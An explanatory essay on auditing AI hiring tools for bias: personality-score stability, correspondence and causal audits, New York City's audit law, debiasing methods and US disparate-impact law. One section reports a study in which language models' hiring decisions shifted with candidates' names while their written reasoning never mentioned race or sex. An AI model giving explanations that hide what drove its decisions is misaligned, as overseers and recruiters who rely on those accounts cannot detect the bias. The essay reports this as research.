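Humantic AI and Crystal sell software that estimates personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Both score people on the DiSC traits of dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, and Humantic AI also gives Big Five scores. Employers can rank candidates by how closely they match an ideal personality, although the company behind DiSC advises against using it to screen applicants.

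A perturbation audit alters one feature of an input, such as glasses or a name, and records how the score changes. Rhea and colleagues ran a version called a stability audit, which uses changes that shouldn't affect anyone's score, so they didn't need to settle whether a résumé reveals personality. The vendors let employers compare a candidate scored from a PDF with one scored from a LinkedIn profile, and so assume that the same person would get about the same result from either.

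The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University and correlated the scores from different versions of their materials. They required a correlation of at least 0.90, a common minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations among the traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
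| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Link to LinkedIn added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn profile scored 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal looks worse than Humantic AI in the first row, but the tests differed. Crystal was tested on a change from PDF to plain text, and Humantic AI only on a change from PDF to Word. Still, the two Crystal versions contained the same words. For two students, the steadiness score was about 30 with plain text and about 60 with the PDF, while for two others it was about 30 points lower with the PDF. Crystal's median steadiness score hardly changed from run to run, so an auditor who looked only at averages would have missed these individual changes.

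Adding a LinkedIn link had an even larger effect on Humantic AI's scores. For extraversion, the correlation between scores with and without the link was 0.08. At that correlation, about 47% of applicants would switch between the top and bottom halves, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The researchers worked out why by submitting trick documents. When a résumé contained a link, the software seemed to import the LinkedIn profile and ignore the résumé. It also stored which email address went with which profile, so a page that was blank except for the address then produced the same personality scores as the profile.

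Some of the other differences may be legitimate, because people write different things on LinkedIn and on a résumé, and they update their profiles over several months. Humantic AI's result for the comparison between profiles and résumés also covers only 27 people, because the researchers had to exclude résumés that mentioned LinkedIn. But an employer that ranks one candidate by résumé and another by profile would be treating the scores as comparable, and they clearly weren't.

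The audit ended in September 2021, and both products may have changed since. It didn't test the match scores that employers use to rank applicants, or follow anyone through to a hiring decision. A stability audit can show that a tool's scores are unreliable, but it can't show that they are accurate, because software that gave every applicant a steadiness score of 50 would pass.

### Sending matched applications

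Auditors can test for discrimination by changing something that signals a person's group. In a matched-application audit, also called a correspondence audit, researchers send employers fictitious applications of equal quality under different names and count the replies. Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 applications in one such audit. Because researchers assign the names at random, a consistent gap in replies must come from the names.

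Suppose 1,000 employers each receive two applications, one with a typically white name and one with a typically Black name. Eighty reply to both and 860 to neither. Another 40 reply only to the white name and 20 only to the Black name. The reply rates are 12% and 10%. Employers that treated both applicants alike don't help to show which name did better, so the test uses only the other 60. If names made no difference, those 60 would split roughly evenly:

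z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

That is above the usual threshold of 1.96. Treating the 2,000 applications as unrelated would give a z of only about 1.4, and the gap could be mistaken for chance.

Audits that send employers fictitious applications don't need their cooperation and measure real decisions. But they capture the combined effect of software and recruiters, so they can't show which caused a gap between groups. They also usually end at the first reply, because a fictitious applicant can't complete a video interview or a game-based assessment. The names used to signal race may also suggest class or age.

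The same method is much easier to use with a language model. An employer might notice two identical résumés, but a researcher can give a model the same résumé thousands of times and change only the name. Webster's experiment with 13 chatbot versions worked this way. But the researcher also chooses the model and the prompt, and the results described earlier changed with both. An audit of a chatbot therefore doesn't establish how an employer's screening system treats applicants, even if the system uses the same chatbot.

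### Tracing how sex affects a score

Matched applications have equal qualifications, but groups in a real applicant pool may differ in experience, education and where they live. If a model gives men higher scores than women, a causal audit estimates how much of the gap, if any, comes from those differences.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, divide the gap into three parts:

Total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

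Suppose a model adds two points for each year of experience, three for a man's first name and one for a man's photograph. The men who apply average one more year of experience than the women, so they score six points higher on average. Two of those points come from a qualification, experience, and three from a proxy, the name, which is not evidence of ability. The last point is a direct effect, the part of the gap that would remain if a man and a woman had the same qualifications and proxies.

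Real models may not simply add up points. An extra year of experience might be worth more to an applicant with a man's name, in which case the size of each part depends on which difference the auditor considers first. Yu and colleagues calculate the effects in both orders and average them.

The researchers also needed résumés with realistic differences between groups. Collections of real résumés rarely record sex or race, so they created 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population data. They took realistic combinations of sex, race, age, education and state for each occupation from census data. They used another long-running survey to help estimate years of experience, and took names from official records. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé. Four language models scored the text, and four vision-language models scored images of the résumés with and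 without a photograph.

In 6 of 120 cases, a direct effect and an indirect one worked in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out, so an auditor comparing average scores would have found no problem. The gap came only through qualifications in 6 other cases, only through proxies in another 6, and through both in 53. An auditor comparing only averages couldn't tell these three kinds of case apart.

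Adding a profile photo noticeably raised the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. That is a good reason to leave photos out, since they contained no information about the applicants' experience or education. However, the photos were computer-generated, and the researchers say hairstyles or glasses may have differed between groups in ways they didn't control.

The researchers also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases without a photo, even though those résumés never stated anyone's sex or race. They explain that the models could infer these from names or education. But by the paper's own definitions, anything a model infers from a name should count as a proxy effect. The cause may be that the researchers grouped variables with many values into broader categories to make their estimates more stable. If they did this with first names, whatever a name revealed beyond its category could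 be counted as part of the direct effect. The split between direct and proxy effects may therefore be unreliable. The photo comparison should be less affected, because any such error would apply to résumés both with and without a photo.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a qualification. Yu and colleagues treat experience and education as qualifications and names and addresses as proxies, but they acknowledge that other choices are possible. If an employer asks for ten years' experience when three would do, their method would count the resulting gap as an effect through qualifications. A causal audit can measure that effect, but whether the job needs that much experience is a separate question.

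### When the vendor pays

In January 2021 HireVue published the results of an audit it had commissioned from ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The audit covered ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, such as new graduates. In a single announcement, HireVue said that the assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias and that it had stopped analysing faces.

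Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected that it was too narrow to support a general claim about HireVue's products. It hadn't examined facial analysis or predictions of employees' performance, which had drawn much of the criticism. The audit may have been sound for the product it covered, but a customer who saw only the announcement could easily have thought it covered more. The audit did raise at least one useful concern, cited by Rhea and colleagues, that bias can also arise when software fails to produce a result for some people, and a comparison of scores would leave those people out.

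Pymetrics gave its auditors much more access. For the 2021 paper *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Christo Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University examined the company's source code to check its claim, which outsiders could not verify, that it tested its models for adverse impact by sex and race before releasing them. They concluded that it did.

Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its cofounder Frida Polli. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and companies also pay the accountants who audit them. The audit's narrow scope matters more, because confirming that a company runs a fairness check doesn't establish that its games predict performance. Rhea and colleagues also list the paper among audits that didn't consider reliability.

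It also doesn't establish that the check works. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 positions that used pymetrics' models. Both findings can be right, because a model may pass on the test sample but fail on the people who apply for a particular job.

### New York's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require yearly bias audits of commercial hiring software. The auditor must be independent, and an employer that uses a covered tool must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The summary compares applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it need not cover age, disability, or whether the scores predict performance.

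Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. An auditor can calculate the required ratios from a spreadsheet of outcomes without seeing the model.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for this information from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

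The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent their notices by email. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers largely decide for themselves whether they are covered, so one that sees its tool as supporting human decisions may conclude that it doesn't need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because one can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer has broken the law.

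Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. The maximum penalty for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Just over half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the first 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible, because those 13 reports contained 386 ratios, so the remaining 4% comes to about 15, or slightly more than one per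 report. With that many ratios, some from very small groups, one low ratio is weak evidence of a problem.

Many of the audits revealed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seem to include results from the same analyses. Another 16% of reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, and in some of those the scores came from a random-number generator. Like the lottery described earlier, random scores can look fair however the tool treats real people.

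Missing information about applicants was an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s passed, and x other applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must lie between

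s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool passed 40 of 100 Asian applicants and 50% of the most successful group. The published ratio of the two pass rates would be 0.8. If another 100 applicants didn't state their race, and all were Asian and failed, the Asian pass rate would fall to 20% and the ratio to 0.4. If all were Asian and passed, the Asian pass rate would be 70%, higher than the other group's.

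Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that applicants whose group was unknown were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the rest. Both figures show that a published ratio above 0.8 can be much less certain than it looks, but they are not estimates of how many tools are biased.

Some companies treated the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor announced whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

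### Who checks the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. This was unlikely to work well, because an applicant who gets no interview can't tell whether the employer used a covered tool. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later.

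In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the law's first two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had also failed to consult the city's technology office, even though it had acknowledged its own limited expertise and arranged for the office's help (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

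The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Demonstrations could matter a great deal, because a website can't show how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

The department has also gained more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief reported in October, in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. However, much of the department's recent activity concerns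 prices and subscriptions.

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but New York's law would still accept pooled data and set no minimum ratio. A Connecticut law that borrows from it takes effect in October 2027. According to Cunningham and Witt, the Connecticut law requires employers to tell people about the tools but doesn't require bias audits, although courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

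## Attempts to remove the bias, and their limits

When an audit finds a disparity, developers can change what the tool takes in, what it learns or how it processes an application, and employers can have a person check the result.

### Taking information out

The simplest remedy is to drop the photograph or video and score only the words. This reduced accuracy only slightly in the interview studies, and in Booth and colleagues' first experiment it also improved the impact ratio. But words contain clues too, such as the languages and hobbies that revealed applicants' ethnicity in the Singapore résumés.

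Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, hides photos, names, birth dates and gender when its recruiters search for candidates. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed whom the recruiters contacted for 58,765 jobs between 2023 and 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex. Recruiters who searched without help from an algorithm contacted women in the database at 0.81 times the rate of men. The study has no figure from before Jobindex hid these details, so hiding them may have narrowed the gap considerably. The remaining gap isn't proof of bias, since the portal may have had more vacancies in trades with few women, although men also had the higher rate in 85% of job categories taken separately.

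Developers can go further and delete the features that best predict group membership. This made Booth and colleagues' video model about as even-handed as random selection, but the model then predicted almost nothing. Deleting a feature such as a degree or a career gap can lose useful information, while keeping it preserves the disparity. When a language model reads a whole résumé, developers have no list of features to delete from.

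### Correcting the training target

If raters scored one group unfairly low, a developer can try to raise that group's scores before training. Retorio says it compares average personality scores across groups and would adjust its training and test data if it found significant differences.

In the earlier formula, b was the raters' penalty. If the developer's estimate of it is b̂, and the developer subtracts that from the penalised group's ratings, the model's best prediction becomes

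E[T | X] + (b − b̂) × P(G = 1 | X)

A developer with a perfect estimate of the raters' penalty could remove it completely, even if a voice or a hobby reveals the applicant's group, but that estimate is hard to get. If women in the training data interviewed 0.2 standard deviations better than men but raters marked them down by 0.3, their average rating would be 0.1 lower than men's. A developer who closed that gap would remove only a third of the penalty.

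Fair ratings don't guarantee fair predictions either, as Booth and colleagues' experiment with matched men and women showed.

Desai, Gupta and Salem, writing in a University of California, Davis, law journal, suggest acknowledging the uncertainty in candidates' data instead. Their method uses a partially ordered set, a list in which some pairs of people aren't ranked against each other. Ruth's 5.8 needn't count as worse than someone else's 6.0 if the likely error is bigger than the difference. They argue that this lets an employer allow for bias without imposing illegal quotas.

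### The same score and cut-off for everyone

A more direct fix would be to add points to a group's finished scores. The US Employment Service did something similar in the 1980s with the General Aptitude Test Battery, which it used to refer people to employers. Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, so the agency reported percentiles within each racial group. The median Black applicant and the median white applicant were both reported at the 50th percentile, although about 84% of white applicants had a higher raw score than the median Black applicant.

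The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. American vendors therefore make their adjustments before anyone applies. They use data on race and sex to choose a model, then apply the same model and cut-off to every applicant.

One method builds the selection rates into training. The model minimises

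Prediction error + μ × (s₁ − s₂)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, and μ sets how much the gap between them matters. A larger μ brings the rates closer together but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

An employer can sometimes reduce bias without losing accuracy, because two equally accurate models can have very different effects. For example, two tests might predict job performance equally well, but one group might average 0.5 standard deviations lower on the first and only 0.1 lower on the second. If the employer passes 30% of the higher-scoring group, the impact ratio is about 0.51 with the first test and 0.89 with the second. The employer has a legal reason to look for such alternatives, because under the 1991 act it can lose a disparate-impact case by refusing to adopt one.

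Pymetrics automated this search. According to Christo Wilson and colleagues, its software looked for the most predictive and least biased set of game features. It tested the resulting model on a separate sample, typically of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each group. The company said it released a model only if every impact ratio was at least 0.8, both when the model passed the top 50% of players and when it passed the top 30%. If no model qualified, its analysts could ask the employer to reconsider which employees counted as good examples, or abandon the model.

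That is a serious effort, and many vendors probably do less. But past players may differ from the people who apply for a particular job, which may be one reason why Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact in 82 positions. "Equally accurate" here also means only that the models were equally good at recognising the 50 to 100 employees whom the employer had rated highly. If those ratings were prejudiced, two equally accurate models could reproduce the prejudice equally well.

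### Why telling a model to be fair isn't enough

An employer that screens résumés with a chatbot usually can't retrain it, but can tell it to ignore race and sex. Earlier studies found that such instructions worked. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) repeated the test with more realistic instructions.

In one study, researchers gave models real résumés from the information-technology sector, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement on fair hiring. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

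Then the researchers added the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. With Meta's details, one Mistral model's gap in interview rates grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three to reason before answering removed the gaps, but racial gaps reappeared when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

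The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but removing it made little difference, so the cause remains unknown. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But with any model, an employer that tests a short prompt and then adds a page about its culture is using a prompt it hasn't tested.

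Reading the models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. A recruiter checking those explanations would have seen only ordinary comments about experience and skills.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model itself. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. They ran the model on texts about people of different races and averaged the activations for each race. They then rescaled the difference between the averages to get a "direction" associated with race, and found one for gender in the same way.

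If v is the list of activations at some point and u is the direction, then ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far along the direction v lies. The edited version is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

where b is now the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about one group average 3 on this scale and texts about the other average 7, the edit moves everything to 5 and leaves the rest of the activations alone. It does this at every layer, for every piece of text. Simply setting the value to zero was cruder, and left some models unable to give valid answers.

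In four models that anyone can download, the edit cut the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue was membership of a college alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college, even though the directions came from a different set of texts written by AI. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

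The method requires access to the model's inner workings, so an employer that rents a closed model can't use it. The study covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women. Someone would have to find and test separate directions for age, disability or looks. A general knowledge test doesn't measure whether the edited model picks people who would do the job well. The edit also wouldn't help a capable applicant who is rejected because the employer insists on a selective degree.

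### Adding a human reviewer

Most employers that use AI hiring tools rely on people to catch the tools' mistakes. In one survey, 80% of organisations using them said they rejected no applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

Researchers at that university tested how well such review works. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 Americans online and gave them four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. The researchers used simulated AI recommendations so that they could control the bias.

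In a hiring experiment, participants filling high-status jobs picked two white candidates 49% of the time without AI advice. The share rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on real software, it favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even people who called the advice poor often followed it. Taking a test of unconscious bias first seemed to weaken stereotyped choices, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

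The experiment probably overstates how easily recruiters follow the advice. Participants had four similar candidates and little time, so using the advice to break a tie was reasonable, and most of them weren't professional recruiters. But prior hiring experience made no clear difference, and *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who distrusted AI could still accept its feedback. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes from the experiment that requiring a human in the loop isn't enough.

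The Danish data are more encouraging. Jobindex's software recommends 100 candidates for each job, and recruiters can use the list or skip it.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Software alone (top of its list) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list: candidates from the list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who used the list: candidates they found afterwards | 0.88 |
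| Recruiters who used the list: all candidates | 0.85 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest result. This conclusion is uncertain because recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the industry and difficulty of the job. The software's own choices had a ratio of 0.71 for jobs where recruiters used the list, which implies about 0.68 for the others. Differences between the jobs could therefore explain much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85.

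It is clearer that recruiters improved on the list itself, since the candidates they picked from it had a ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for its top entries. The recruiters could also search a database of 180,000 other people, which Wilson and colleagues' participants could not do. A reviewer who can look for candidates the software missed has a better chance of correcting it than one who can only approve or reject its suggestions.

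### Are algorithms less biased than recruiters?

Vendors reply that the human alternative is biased too. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. A vendor can run a model on thousands of test cases before using it and change it if the results are bad, which nobody can do with a recruiter.

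The best direct evidence for the vendors is a 2022 field study by Pisanelli, which *Computer says 'no'* (2023) summarises. The gap between men and women in interview invitations was almost two thirds smaller when a simple language model screened résumés than when recruiters did. But Jobindex's software was less balanced than recruiters working alone. Kaya and Bogers suggest it may have learned from years when recruiters could still see names and photos.

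A tested algorithm can be less biased than the recruiters it replaces, but an employer has to compare its own tool with its own recruiters to know whether that is true in its case. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a review by Raghavan and colleagues, who found that vendors often don't substantiate their claims about reducing bias.

### Can a tool be blind to race and gender?

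In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), Drage and Mackereth object to the idea behind many of these remedies. They studied the marketing of HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, another seller of video interviews. Retorio described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color". The recruitment platform Censia offered an "anonymous mode" that recruiters could switch on and off, but admitted that this couldn't eliminate bias.

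Drage and Mackereth argue that race and gender are systems of power, not labels attached to an otherwise neutral person. These systems affect what people get to do, how others read their behaviour, and what employers think a good candidate looks like. A tool that leaves out the labels still measures everyone against standards that developed around white men. It may also assess candidates less well, because it can't take their circumstances into account.

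A hiring model that has no information about applicants' sex can underrate women. Suppose 60% of the women with a career gap could do a job well, but only 30% of the men with one, perhaps because more of the women had left work to raise children. With equal numbers of each, the model would give everyone with a gap a 45% chance of doing the job well, which is too low for the women. Scoring the sexes differently would be illegal in the United States, but an employer could ask people why they stopped working.

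The argument is weaker as a criticism of particular tools, since Drage and Mackereth analysed advertisements and didn't test any software. Their use of quantum physics to argue that observing a candidate changes what one sees adds little. A remedy can also help without resting on a correct theory of race. Karvonen and Marks reduced the effect of a name on a model's decisions, which is useful even if much of the disadvantage remains. Drage and Mackereth accept that AI tools may help employers recruit more diverse staff, but they are right that a vendor who has removed the effect of a name shouldn't claim to have removed race.

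Even a remedy that worked perfectly for every group would not establish what the score measures. If a video tool gives people higher marks for conscientiousness when there is a bookshelf behind them, its developer could adjust it until men and women, and every racial group, passed at the same rate, and a recruiter could review every rejection, but the bookshelf would still not be evidence of whether an applicant can do the job.

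## What the law forbids and who answers for it

US discrimination law doesn't require a hiring tool to be accurate. An employer could score applicants by their bookshelves without having to justify it, as long as the scores didn't disadvantage a protected group. If they did, the employer might have to show that bookshelves are relevant to the job. That duty goes back to a dispute over an intelligence test at a power station.

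### Griggs v. Duke Power

Before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina restricted Black employees to its Labor department, according to the North Carolina History Project's *Griggs v. Duke Power*. In 1955 the company began requiring a high-school diploma for its better departments. It added written tests in 1965, on the day Title VII, the act's employment section, took effect. Willie Griggs and twelve Black colleagues sued.

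The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the workers in 1971. The diploma rule excluded a larger share of Black people than white people, since only 12% of Black men in the state had finished high school, compared with 34% of white men. Duke Power also had no evidence that either the diploma or the tests predicted performance. Employees who had never met the requirements were doing satisfactory work in the departments that now imposed them.

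The court ruled 8–0 that employers could still use intelligence tests that reasonably measured job performance, but that good intentions were no longer a defence for using tests that didn't.

### The three steps, applied to a face score

Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, after a 1989 Supreme Court decision made these cases harder to win. A disparate-impact case that reaches trial now has three steps.

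The applicant must first show that a "particular employment practice" causes a disparity. Figures for the whole workforce usually aren't enough, because the gap might come from who applied or from another stage of hiring. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

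Suppose Ruth's employer scores photographs for conscientiousness. The tool passes 2,500 of 5,000 white applicants and 350 of 1,000 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.70. With this many applicants, chance isn't a plausible explanation. The applicants' lawyers would need records from the photo stage itself to show that the gap didn't come from the knockout questions. They wouldn't need to work out which part of the face affected the network's scores, because the 1991 act lets a court treat a process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts.

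The employer would have trouble with the second step, at least as courts have traditionally understood it. The published evidence ties such scores to people's descriptions of themselves and to estimated pay, but not to performance in this job. The employer would need to compare the scores with the work of people it had hired, or show both that the tool measures conscientiousness and that the job requires it.

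Even with that evidence, the employer could lose at the third step if it were able to score interview answers instead of photographs. In Booth and colleagues' mock interviews, words alone predicted the raters' scores almost as well as words, voices and faces together, and produced a better impact ratio. But an employer could reply that agreement with raters doesn't measure job performance either, and that recording interviews costs more than collecting photographs.

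Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Age and disability come under separate statutes. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages older people by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids a test that screens out a disabled individual unless the test is job-related and necessary, so disabled applicants don't necessarily need statistics. Someone whose illness stiffens their face could challenge a score for facial expression even if nobody else with that illness had applied.

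### The federal government changes sides

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, and in June 2026 it adopted an enforcement plan that formally prioritizes intentional discrimination, according to the National Law Review.

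Five days after that plan, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) would keep the three steps but make each one much harder for applicants. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to offer detailed evidence of causation from the start and prove that their alternative works just as well at no greater cost.

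The office lists requirements that it presumes are job-related, including aptitude tests and high-school graduation, the same kinds of requirement that Duke Power lost its case over. Face scores aren't on the list, but an employer could cite the study of MBA graduates and argue that a weak link between face scores and pay is rational enough.

The office mainly argues that the threat of lawsuits over statistics pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination. The office also objects to the cost of proving that a test is valid. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance.

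These are real problems, but the office has a harder time explaining *Griggs*, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that, given the plant's history of segregation, there was at least a serious risk of such intent. It concludes that disparate impact should be used only to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

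That would allow few claims about software. Pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from its models, yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants for 82 positions. Few people would infer from this that the company or its customers meant to exclude those applicants. Under the office's reading, the applicants would probably have a claim only if the company's games had no plausible connection to the work.

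The opinion could also discourage vendors from fixing their tools. The office argues that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. The opinion doesn't discuss algorithms, but a vendor that rejects a model because too few Black applicants pass might fit that description. Vendors would then risk being sued whether they check impact ratios or ignore them, though on different grounds.

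Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows writes that the legal test is the same for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" This test suits hiring software better than a search for motives, because a model has no motives and an employer can often check whether its scores predict performance.

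The opinion doesn't change the law that judges apply. It binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* warns that it can't protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. Some states have strengthened their own rules, including New Jersey, which in December 2025 adopted detailed disparate impact regulations that cover automated hiring tools. Still, applicants have lost the help of an agency that could demand an employer's records without first winning a ruling.

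### Do the Uniform Guidelines still stand?

In 1978, four federal agencies jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The agencies are now withdrawing from the guidelines one at a time.

The government's personnel office, OPM, deleted references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July 2026. The Labor Department's version applied to federal contractors, and OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed it on 26 October. The EEOC's version matters most to private employers. On 16 October the agency sent the White House a final rule to rescind the interpretive parts. DirectEmployers, an employers' association, expects the rule to take effect in January 2027.

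The EEOC's version therefore still appears to be in force in early December 2026, though perhaps not for long. Repealing the record-keeping parts would take longer, because the agency has to propose the repeal and take comments first. In June the White House extended its approval for collecting those records until 2029.

Withdrawing the guidelines won't end liability for disparate impact, which is in the statute. The statute doesn't include the four-fifths threshold, which judges have long treated as a rule of thumb. Employers would mainly lose an agreed description of what evidence is adequate to support a test.

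### Mobley v. Workday

Title VII was written for employers, employment agencies and unions, and has no provision for software companies. The main test of whether a vendor can be liable is Derek Mobley's 2023 case against Workday, whose software many large companies use to handle applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs, once less than an hour after applying in the middle of the night.

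Workday's defence is that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that the company is an employment agency, but allowed him to argue that it acts as the employers' agent. The law also covers agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had handed over part of the decision to software that recommends some candidates and rejects others. A company whose spreadsheet employers use to sort applicants wouldn't be an agent, because the spreadsheet only carries out the user's instructions. The judge had to assume at this stage that Mobley's allegations were true, so she didn't find that Workday had discriminated, or even that it had rejected him.

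In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which people have to join individually. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

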